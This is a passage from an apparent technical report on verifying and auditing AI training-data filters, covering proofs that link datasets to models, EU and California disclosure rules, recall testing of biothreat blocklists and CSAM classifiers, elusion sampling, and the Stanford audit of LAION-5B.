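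The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to produce. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation for a small network that reads handwritten digits. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition network. Choi and colleagues' main experiment had 18,000 steps, which would take about six months to prove at that rate.

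Researchers have tried to prove claims about smaller parts of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset, as the natural starting point because some methods change only a small add-on and leave the large model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a proof that fails if the developer swaps in a document that the declared data policy does not allow. This is close to the proof needed to support a filter log, but it covers only the fine-tuning data, not the billions of web pages used earlier in training.

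In the method of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. Because the developer doesn't have to prove the training itself, the method can handle much larger models, but the proof contains no information about which documents went into training.

Secure hardware requires less computation. Some processors can run a program in an area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, then sign a statement of which program ran on which data. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this for preparing training data as well as for training. One signed statement contains the hashes of a dataset before and after a preprocessing program ran on it. Another links the resulting dataset to a model. If the program is the filter and the hashes match, the two statements link the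 original collection to the finished model, which a filter log doesn't do.

Most of the added time comes from hashing. When the program read a small sample of books from disk and hashed each record as it went, preprocessing took 379 seconds instead of 236. Loading the sample into memory first reduced the extra time to about one second, but web-scale datasets don't fit into memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a single graphics processor, whereas developers train large models on thousands. *Atlas* (2025), which presents a similar framework, leaves coordination between several secure machines to future work.

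| Work | What it links | What it assumes | Cost | Largest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Dataset and model | The auditor may see the data, code and weights, and can rerun parts of training | 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining | 1 billion parameters |
| Liu and Sharma | Each training step and its data | The developer can't forge or alter the program that signs the chain | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
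| Kaizen, as cited by Liang and colleagues | Dataset and model | The cryptography is sound | About 15 minutes per training step | VGG-11, an image network |
| Liang and colleagues | Model and test results | The developer commits to the model before seeing the test | 131 seconds for the parts measured | 13 billion parameters |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Original data, filtered data and model | Intel's and NVIDIA's chips are trustworthy, and nobody tampers with them physically | Under 11% for common operations, about 60% for preprocessing from disk | 124 million parameters trained in full, 8 billion fine-tuned |

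None of these experiments trained a model of the size that leading companies sell. The 13-billion figure is also the least relevant to filtering, because it comes from timing parts of a finished model.

### What the proofs leave uncovered

Even a perfect link between dataset and model helps only if it covers all the model's training data. If the developer commits to the filter's output and later adds synthetic text, such as Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages, an audit of the filter will miss the added text. The commitment should instead cover the files that the training program read, with a record of which ones the filter had checked.

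Later training stages are harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and learns from scores for them, so much of the data doesn't exist until training is under way. A developer can't commit to that data in advance, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. A chain that records each step as it happens might work better, though Liu and Sharma tested theirs on pretraining, the first and longest stage.

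Filters also change while a developer is preparing its data. Suppose a company filters its first thousand files with one word list, updates the list, and filters the rest with the new one. An auditor who reruns the new list on everything will find decisions that don't match the log, even if nobody did anything wrong. The developer therefore has to log which version it used for each file and keep a copy of every version, including any public blocklist it downloaded.

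Auditors can't recheck some removed material because the developer isn't legally allowed to keep it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that possessing CSAM is illegal in the United States, which makes it harder to test safety measures against it. The developer can delete a file and leave its hash in the tree to prove that the file was there, but an auditor can't run a classifier on a hash. The auditor can only check the record of the decision, the source and the report to the authorities. That record can be incomplete, and Amazon's reports, for example, lacked source details.

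This audit can show that a filter ran, but it doesn't show whether the filter catches harmful content. If the virus post is written in slang and the classifier scores it 0.03, the log will list it as retained, the auditor's rerun will produce 0.03 again, and every hash will match. A filter that removed nothing would pass the same audit. The audit is still useful, because a measurement of a filter's recall is relevant only if the tested filter is the one that processed the training data.

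### What the law requires developers to disclose

No disclosure rule in the European Union or California requires any of these proofs. The part of the EU's AI Act closest to filtering requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they curated it, for example by cleaning and filtering. Developers must show this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models, or to national authorities if they request it, but don't have to publish it.

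The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a form for this documentation. It has entries for how the developer prepared its data and for methods of detecting unsuitable data, such as CSAM. The final version also covers how developers obtain and select data and use synthetic data, which the Open Data Institute welcomed in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*. Neither the form nor the Act requires removal counts by category or measured error rates. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt if they meet certain conditions, as the law firm AKD notes in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

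Every provider, including providers of open-source models, must also publish a separate summary of its training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers all training stages and has a section on synthetic data, so in these respects it is broader than many filter logs. However, it requires only a "general description of measures taken" to remove illegal content, and providers do not have to disclose details of their internal practices.

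That section covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as CSAM and terrorist material. A published virology paper is legal, so a developer can leave out any filter it uses against biological threats. Readers also can't use the template to work out how much a filter removed. Developers report the size of their text data only after processing, and only by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a filter could delete 90% of a collection of 9 trillion tokens without changing which range the developer ticks.

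The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office has been able to take enforcement action since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but the Commission states that it will not check whether a developer used specific content for training, which a hash tree would help to show.

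California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Among other things, they must disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and for what purpose, and whether they used synthetic data. A developer could apparently meet the requirement about cleaning by writing "We removed harmful content to make the model safer." The law does not require the filter's rules, the number of removals or any test results.

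### What system cards and classifier vendors disclose

The system cards that companies publish with their models are about as brief as these public rules allow. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, lists pornography, violence and CSAM among the filtered content. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, names only general methods, such as deduplication and classification, and no categories of harm. None of the three gives a threshold, a removal count or an error rate for its training-data filters, or a way to check that the filters ran.

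Longer statements can be just as hard to check. In its 2025 post on child safety, OpenAI writes that it detects and removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed cases. It names the tools, including a classifier from Thorn, that it uses on files people upload to its products, but doesn't say which ones it uses on training data, so a reader can't tell whether they are the same.

Developers that buy a classifier may not know its error rates. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) says that fewer than five commercial classifiers can detect new CSAM, and that customers usually can't find out how well they perform or even how they work. Some vendors train on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which can miss pictures where the child's face isn't visible.

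François and colleagues want vendors to publish performance data for each classifier, including separate figures for photographs and AI-generated images, and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. They argue that knowing a classifier's weaknesses lets a company send the affected images to human reviewers, and that without this knowledge it may set the wrong threshold or give up on the tool.

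## Testing filters on labelled examples of known harm

To measure how much harmful content a filter catches, an auditor must run it on items that people have already judged. For a known category, such as virus protocols or CSAM, the auditor can use a labelled test set, files from a hash list, or a seeded test, in which they plant harmful items in the data stream.

### How to set up the tests

The auditor runs the filter on a labelled test set and compares its decisions with the labels. Recall depends only on the harmful items and the false-positive rate only on the harmless ones, so the test set can contain a much larger share of harmful items than the web does. Precision measured on such a test set doesn't carry over to the web, because it changes with the share of harmful items.

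The results apply to the training data only under certain conditions:

- The auditor uses the same word lists, classifier and threshold that processed the training data. If the developer published a hash of the filter, the auditor can check this.
- The test items go through the same preprocessing. A classifier that recognises a virus protocol in clean text may miss it after a PDF converter has merged two columns.
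- The test set has enough examples in each language and format. A score for English web pages tells an auditor nothing about scanned documents in Thai.
- The developer did not use the test items, or near-copies of them, to build the filter.
- The people who label the items don't know what the filter decided, and they label items it retained as well as items it removed.

To test hash matching, an auditor can take files whose fingerprints are on the list, make altered copies (for instance, resized, cropped or compressed ones), and count how many the filter matches. Very few people can legally possess CSAM, so a child-protection body would have to run this test. Other auditors can add the fingerprints of harmless pictures to a copy of the list and test with those, because the matching software handles every fingerprint the same way.

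A seeded test covers the whole pipeline, so it can reveal problems that testing the classifier by itself would miss. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of virus protocols in clean text. Before the pipeline runs, an auditor hides 300 protocols in the raw data, 100 each as web pages, PDFs and posts in a forum archive. The filter removes 94 of the web pages, 70 of the PDFs and none of the forum posts. The text extraction probably damaged some of the PDFs, and the forum archive probably never went through the filter.

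Rules unrelated to harm can also remove planted items. A rule against short or duplicate documents, for example, might remove a protocol before it reaches the harm filter. The auditor can detect this by planting a harmless text of the same length and format alongside each protocol. If the harmless texts disappear too, the removal of the protocols doesn't show that the harm filter caught them.

The staff who run the pipeline shouldn't know which items the auditor planted, and before training starts, the auditor has to remove any that the filter missed. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about the removal rate. If the filter removes 94 of 100 planted web pages, its true removal rate for such pages could be between about 88% and 97%.

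### How the biothreat filter works

O'Brien and colleagues published an unusually detailed account of a filter and its errors. The filter targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning technical biology related to biological weapons but harmless enough to study openly. They took their labels from WMDP-Bio, a public set of test questions about such knowledge. Its makers also provide 24,453 papers on the target topics and 66,360 on general biology, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

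The team divided the papers into training, validation and test portions. It used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from each of the 15,231 target papers in the training portion. It then used the model to classify whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, a cutoff it had chosen using the validation papers.

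The final blocklist has 6,178 terms. The paper prints a random sample of 100, which includes many virus names but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that biologists use to make cells glow. Two such terms are enough for the blocklist to flag a document.

The stricter version of the filter removes every document that the blocklist flags. The other version passes flagged documents to a classifier, which the team built on ModernBERT, a small language model, and trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and removes a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

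According to the paper's main text, the blocklist terms came from all 24,453 target papers. That would give the filter an unfair advantage, because some of its terms would come from the papers it was tested on. According to the more detailed appendix, which is probably right, the terms came from only the 15,231 training papers. An audit would need to check this, and could do so using the team's published code.

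### How the threshold changed the removals

The choice of filter made a large difference to how much text the team removed. These are the figures for the last phase of training, which started with about 89 million documents:

| Filter | Share removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
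| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

In the main phase, the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents, and adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%.

The team settled on a threshold of 0.0105 and did little further tuning, to avoid fitting the filter too closely to its test data. To judge that choice, an auditor would have to run the classifier on labelled documents at several thresholds and compare the recall.

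Adding a classifier after the blocklist can only lower recall, because the classifier never sees the documents that the blocklist missed. If the blocklist catches a share *r*₁ of the target documents and the classifier then removes a share *r*₂ of those, the recall of the whole filter is:

*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

With a blocklist recall of 98%, a classifier that removes 95% of the target documents it receives would bring the whole filter's recall to about 93%. The paper's table of test scores covers only the blocklist, so readers can't calculate the two-stage filter's recall from it.

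The team also replaced the documents that the two-stage version removed from the last phase. It used other documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the model would still see a similar amount of scientific text. The classifier's mistakes therefore matter more, because the replacements could include target documents that it wrongly approved.

### What the blocklist's scores describe

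O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on papers and other documents that it had not been built from. They ran the test once without web documents and once with them. The last two rows of this table follow from their published percentages and the size of the test sets:

| | Without web documents | With web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Other documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
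| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| Target documents missed | about 194 | about 194 |
| Other documents wrongly flagged | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |

They conclude that the filter probably removes the vast majority of target documents. That inference depends on how precise the recall figure is and which documents it describes.

For a recall *r* measured on *n* harmful documents, the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). In the test without web documents, this is √(0.9802 × 0.0198 / 9,782), or about 0.14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the measured recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 97.7% to 98.3%.

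This calculation wrongly assumes that the documents are independent. Only 2,444 of the target documents are original papers. The other 7,338 are rewrites of these papers by a smaller Llama model, about three per paper. If the blocklist always caught or missed all four versions of a paper together, the test would in effect have only 2,444 documents. The standard error would double, and the interval would widen to 97.5–98.6%.

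Even the wider interval is narrow, but it applies only to PubMed papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio selected and a language model's rewrites of them. Testing another 10,000 such papers would narrow the interval further but wouldn't show how the filter performs on blog posts.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled data consists almost entirely of scientific papers, and that classifiers trained on such data may do badly on other text that could contain the same knowledge, such as news articles, lecture transcripts or exam questions. To counter this, they used the smaller Llama model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They kept all versions of a paper in the same portion of the data so that the filter was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had learned from.

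The rewrites are useful for testing other formats, but they probably keep most of the original technical terms, so they are a weak test of how filters handle slang or everyday words, as in the earlier virus post.

The blocklist requires two listed terms, so it can have low recall on short posts even if it has high recall on full papers about the same subject. Suppose listed terms appeared at random in texts about the target topics, on average once every 500 words. A 5,000-word paper would contain ten of them on average and would almost certainly contain at least two. A 300-word post would contain at least two only about 12% of the time.

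The precision figures also depend on what is in the test set. In the test without web pages, the blocklist wrongly flagged about 53% of the non-target documents, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the main training data. General biology papers share more terms with the target papers than most web pages do. The team added texts on cybersecurity, economics, physics, chemistry and law to make the comparison more varied.

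WMDP-Bio's general biology collection was filtered by keyword to exclude papers on the target topics. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out some of the hardest cases, such as a harmless paper on vaccine policy that mentions the same viruses. The blocklist might therefore wrongly flag an even larger share of ordinary biology papers than it did in the test.

### Why the web documents could not reveal a miss

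O'Brien and colleagues took about 75,000 documents from their web data and had Llama 3.3 70B label them, after adjusting its instructions until it did well on the validation papers. The blocklist had already flagged all of these documents, so the test was less realistic than it would have been with documents drawn from all the web data.

The table shows the effect. Adding 1,027 target documents from the web added no misses, and adding 6,637 harmless ones produced about 6,640 more false alarms. The blocklist flagged every web document in the test, harmful or not, because web documents were included only if the blocklist had already flagged them. Its recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21% only because the test now included 1,027 documents it could not have missed.

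Checking mainly the items that a filter flagged leads to verification bias, a problem that medical researchers know from diagnostic tests. If doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious, they won't find the tumours that the scans missed, and the scans will appear more accurate than they are. In the same way, the filter will appear to miss less harmful content than it does.

How much this could matter here depends on what was in the documents that the blocklist let through. The main phase of training had 410 million documents, of which the blocklist flagged 34.5 million. Llama labelled about 11% of the flagged documents it saw as targets. If its labels were right and those documents were typical, the blocklist caught about 3.9 million targets. The blocklist's recall then depends on how common targets were among the other 375 million documents:

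| Target documents among those not flagged | Number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 million | 51% |

One in a hundred seems unlikely, since only about one in nine of the flagged documents was a target. But the published test scores can't distinguish between the first two rows, which differ by a factor of ten in the number of missed documents. To narrow this down, someone would have to label a random sample of the documents the blocklist did not flag.

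The team reasonably chose flagged documents because it wanted to train the classifier on text like that in the real training data, and the classifier is only run on documents that the blocklist has flagged. The same web documents would therefore be suitable for testing the classifier, but they can't be used to measure how much the blocklist missed.

Even then, the labels would not be independent of the classifier, which had learned from other labels by the same Llama model and may share its mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the main phase's documents, almost exactly the share expected from Llama's labels. This suggests that it learned to reproduce Llama's labels well, but a biologist might label some documents differently from both models.

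The claim that the filter removes the vast majority of target documents is well supported for research papers like those in WMDP-Bio. It is plausible for the rest of the web, because the blocklist is long and two matches are enough, but these test scores are not good evidence for it there.

### What hash matching can and cannot find

Hash matching avoids many of these problems, because it doesn't have to generalise from examples, but it recognises only files on its list. Its recall for a whole category is therefore the product of two shares:

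recall = share of harmful files on the list × share of those that the software matches

Suppose an auditor finds that the software matches 99% of altered copies of listed images. If the list covers 60% of the abusive images in a training dataset, overall recall is about 59%. If it covers 10%, recall is about 10%. The auditor can measure the match rate, but nobody can determine the coverage from the list alone, because coverage also depends on how many abusive images are missing from it.

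Coverage also changes over time, because a dataset collected today contains photographs that nobody had reported when the developer downloaded its list of fingerprints. AI image generators add to the problem because each picture they produce is new, and its fingerprint isn't on the list until someone finds the picture and adds it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, NCMEC offers a list for AI-generated CSAM, but it also contains only images that people have already identified.

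The software also has to suit the format. The guide recommends Meta's PDQ, which compares images, and YouTube's CSAI Match, which compares videos. A developer that used only an image matcher could report a successful test without checking its videos.

### OpenAI's classifier for new images

OpenAI (2026) released its own classifier for new CSAM on 16 November, with a model card that gives error rates, which vendors rarely publish. The classifier gives each image a score, which human reviewers can use to decide what to look at first. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has vetted.

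OpenAI's model card has separate sections on offline tests, which use a fixed set of labelled images, and on tests with images from real use. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases for training and testing, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). This access solves the legal problem of building a labelled test set for CSAM. But past cases consist of images that somebody found and reported, so images that are hard to detect may be underrepresented.

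OpenAI also broke the results down by the estimated age, race and sex of the people in the images. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others, which made it between 2.5 and 4 times as likely to miss an abusive image tagged as showing a Black child.

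A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the test had included only 100 images of Black children, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 71%, well below the results for the other groups. An average over all images could hide the difference. If one image in ten showed a Black child and recall for the rest was 88%, the overall figure would be about 85%.

Rodriguez and colleagues don't conclude that OpenAI's classifier is worse than its competitors', because other companies haven't published comparable figures and their classifiers may have the same problem or a bigger one. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police database of abuse images, to perform differently. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which makes it harder to find out what the classifier gets wrong.

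The card's stated limitations include the field's lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. Both make the test harder to repeat, because two laboratories can define CSAM differently and an outside auditor generally can't obtain the images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a blog post from the makers of a free moderation tool, organisations need a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before OpenAI will approve them, which may exclude many academic researchers.

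### Why 72% confirmed does not mean 72% caught

In actual use, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's image alerts as new CSAM, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. This figure measures precision, because the reviewers were checking images the classifier had already flagged.

As with Amazon's review, such a figure doesn't measure recall, because it excludes images the classifier did not flag. If the reviewers confirmed 720 of 1,000 alerts, the classifier may have missed 80 cases of new CSAM (90% recall) or 6,480 (10% recall). Treating the 72% as recall would be the same verification bias as with the biothreat blocklist.

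OpenAI also estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* attributes this figure to OpenAI's internal evaluations, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes it to early tests with partners.

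Both articles also report that the flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive, which is the same result expressed differently. If one tool flags 100 images and another flags 52, and both find the same number of abusive ones, the second tool's precision is 100/52, or about 1.9, times as high. This helps the people who have to look at the images, but it doesn't show that the new classifier finds more abuse. Both tools could be missing the same abusive images.

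IT之家's *OpenAI 推出儿童性虐待内容检测工具，加强儿童网络安全防护* reports that one in four flagged cases at invideo AI, a video company that partners with OpenAI, ended in a ban. This figure can't be compared with the 72%, because a company might decide against a ban for reasons unrelated to whether the alert was correct.

Precision would also change if a developer used the classifier to filter training data. If one in 1,000 images in actual use is abusive and the classifier catches 80% of them, a precision of 72% implies that it wrongly flags about one harmless image in 3,200. With the same error rates, its precision would be only about 2.5% in a training dataset where one image in 100,000 is abusive. Recall could change too if the training images looked different from those in the test, so the developer would need to measure both again on its own data.

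## Sampling what the filter let through

The harmful documents that a filter missed are in the retained set, so an auditor can estimate their number by reading a random sample of it. The auditor could instead estimate the number from the filter's recall on a labelled test set, but would then have to assume that the test documents resemble the real ones and know how many harmful documents the collection originally held.

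### How lawyers check a search

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over its relevant documents. Companies have too many emails to read, so they search them with keywords or classifiers. To find out what the search missed, they read a random sample of the documents it left out. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

A low elusion rate can still mean that many relevant documents were missed. In a 2023 patent dispute, according to FindLaw's *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, a company called Deal Genius handed over 54 documents after its keyword searches. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents left over and found two more relevant ones. The elusion rate was only 0.08%, but it implies about 490 missed documents among those left over, nine times as many as the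 company had handed over. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two finds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 missed documents to 1,780.

The special master, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. In the order, he or she gave 2% as an example of a benchmark that the two sides might agree on, but warned that a low elusion rate may not be enough when the pile is large and relevant documents are rare. Before the order, one extra search term had turned up 28 relevant documents.

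Harmful documents are usually rare in training data too, and training sets are far larger than the collections lawyers review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In a training set of 400 million documents, two percentage points is 8 million documents.

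Rarity can also make a useless filter look good. If *b* is the share of all documents that the filter removes, and *p* and *r* are again the prevalence and the recall, then:

elusion rate = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *b*)

If one document in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that removes nothing has an elusion rate of only 0.01%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which derives this formula for checking language models' answers, therefore advises against comparing reductions in the rate across collections with different prevalence. It also points out that anyone who knows *p* and *b* can calculate recall from the elusion rate and vice versa, so a developer that publishes both from the same data has not provided two independent pieces of evidence.

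### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who reads a sample of training data will often find nothing harmful in it. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns that finding nothing in a small sample gives a false impression of perfect recall, and that people who test their own search have an incentive to keep the sample small. Reporting a count of zero together with an upper bound on how much harmful content could remain removes that incentive.

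As with the false log entries, the chance that *n* random documents include no harmful ones is (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is now the harmful share of the retained set. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q*, so:

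*q* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would contain no harmful documents. The table applies the rule to a retained set of 400 million documents, assuming a person needs one minute per document.

| Documents read, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Harmful documents that could remain | Reading time |
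|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4 million | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40,000 | 500 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 400 | 50,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about 25 years full-time. The true number of harmful documents could be zero in every row, but the sample can't show that.

Whether a sample of practical size is good enough depends on how common the harm is. O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat blocklist let through about 375 million documents in the main phase of training. If a random sample of 3,000 of them had contained no targets, the blocklist's recall would have been at least 91%, based on the earlier estimate that it caught about 3.9 million targets. If a sample of 30,000 had contained none, the minimum would have been 99%. The team had Llama label more than twice that many flagged documents, so it could have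 labeled a sample of 30,000 too.

This calculation also needs a sample of the removed documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post for legal professionals, warns that using an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. If an auditor assumed that all 34.5 million documents the blocklist flagged were targets, the sample of 3,000 would give a recall of 99% instead of 91%.

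Random sampling is impractical for much rarer material. Amazon confirmed 4,376 CSAM images among at least 2 billion files. If its scan caught at least 90% of such images, it missed no more than 486, or about one file in 4 million. To show this, the company would have to check a random sample of about 12 million files that the scan let through and find no such images.

A developer can also cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by repeating the test. If one retained document in 1,000 is harmful and the developer reads 1,000 of them, the chance of finding none is 37%. If the developer finds any, makes a trivial change to the filter and draws a new sample, it has another 37% chance of finding none. After five attempts, the chance of at least one clean sample is 90%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same problem among lawyers who use a test they call "accept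 on zero", go back to searching after each failure and then test again. A filter log should therefore record every sample the developer drew, including those that led to changes.

### Sampling by score

An auditor can save a lot of reading by using the classifier's scores. Documents that scored just below the removal threshold are more likely to be harmful than the rest of the retained set, so the auditor groups the retained documents by score and reads a larger share of the borderline group. To estimate the total number of harmful documents, the auditor weights each one found by the share of its group that was read. If the auditor read one in 100 documents in a group, each harmful document found there counts as 100.

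Here is an invented example with 400 million retained documents and a threshold of 0.8:

| Score | Documents | Documents read | Harmful ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 1 million | 3,000 | 150 | 50,000 |
| Below 0.3 | 399 million | 3,000 | 0 | 0 (at most 399,000) |

A simple random sample of 6,000 would have included about 15 borderline documents, of which probably no more than one would have been harmful. Splitting the sample gives a fairly precise estimate of the number of harmful documents in the borderline group, between about 42,000 and 58,000.

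The rule of three also applies to the low-scoring documents. The 3,000 sampled were all clean, but the group could still contain nearly 400,000 harmful ones. An auditor who reports 50,000 as the total number of harmful documents remaining is assuming that the classifier was right about the documents it scored lowest. That assumption fails when a kind of harm was missing from the classifier's training examples. A single harmful document in the low-scoring sample would have represented 133,000 in the group and raised the estimate from 50,000 to 183,000.

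Two-stage filters need a similar split. At a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier passed about 30 million documents that the blocklist had flagged. These went into the training data along with the 375 million that the blocklist had not flagged. Targets are probably more common among the 30 million, so an auditor should sample the two groups separately. Leaving out either group would hide one stage's misses. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses sellers of legal search software of doing this by reporting their own tool's recall and ignoring documents lost at earlier and later stages.

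### When the reader of the sample is wrong

The rule of three assumes that the reader recognises every harmful document in the sample. If the reader recognises only a share *s* of them and finds none in *n* documents, the upper bound is 3/(*sn*). For a reader who recognises 75%, the bound after 3,000 documents rises from 0.1% to 0.13%, or from 400,000 harmful documents to 533,000.

False alarms do more damage when harm is rare. Developers increasingly use language models to judge documents, and these make both kinds of mistake. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a paper made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. The study corrected its results with the Rogan–Gladen formula, in which *s* is the judge's recall and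 *f* its false-positive rate:

true share = (measured share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction hardly changes a measured share of 20%, but it reduces 5% to about 2%. It stops being useful at shares as low as those in filtered training data. Given 3,000 documents, the same judge would flag about 96 on average if none were harmful, and 98 or 99 if one in 1,000 were. Chance alone moves the count by up to about 19 in either direction, so the auditor could not tell the two cases apart.

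Having people check every document the model flags is better. A model could read 3 million documents and pass on about 96,000, which people could check in 1,600 hours instead of the 50,000 needed for all 3 million. This removes most of the false alarms, but people never see the harmful documents the model missed. The auditor can allow for these by dividing the number of confirmed harmful documents by the model's recall, *s*, provided that the model misses the same share of harmful documents in the sample as it did in the test that measured its recall.

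That is doubtful if the judge resembles the filter, as Llama resembles the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained on Llama's labels. Using several independent readers helps. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* notes that a fourth assessor is more likely to agree with the majority vote of three others than with any one of them.

### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

Outsiders have audited several publicly released datasets. The best-known audit is the Stanford Internet Observatory's study of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images with their captions. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

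LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, had already filtered it. Its original announcement warned that even the "safe mode" of its search tool might show harmful content. In response to press reports about the study, LAION (2023) described its filters as "rigorous". Thiel criticized them in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). LAION had used a model to compare each image with keywords for unwanted content, and he thought some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that an image model hasn't really learned. LAION had also scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, but images with very high scores stayed in the dataset.

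The study confirmed about 1,000 images as CSAM, or one in 5.8 million. At that rate, Thiel would have needed about 17 million random images for a 95% chance of including even one, so he started with the images whose keywords and scores looked most suspicious. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that can recognise altered copies of known CSAM. The researchers never viewed the pictures, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's hotline for such material, confirmed matches where they could.

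Thiel then widened the search in three ways:

- He looked for images with similar themes to the confirmed ones, using numerical descriptions of the pictures that came with the dataset. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one part of the dataset, where 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, or 4.5%.
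- He ran images that PhotoDNA had not recognised through a classifier from Thorn and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. This could find abuse images that were not on any list.
- He compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a list from NCMEC. This misses any picture that someone has changed even slightly, but it doesn't require the picture to be online.

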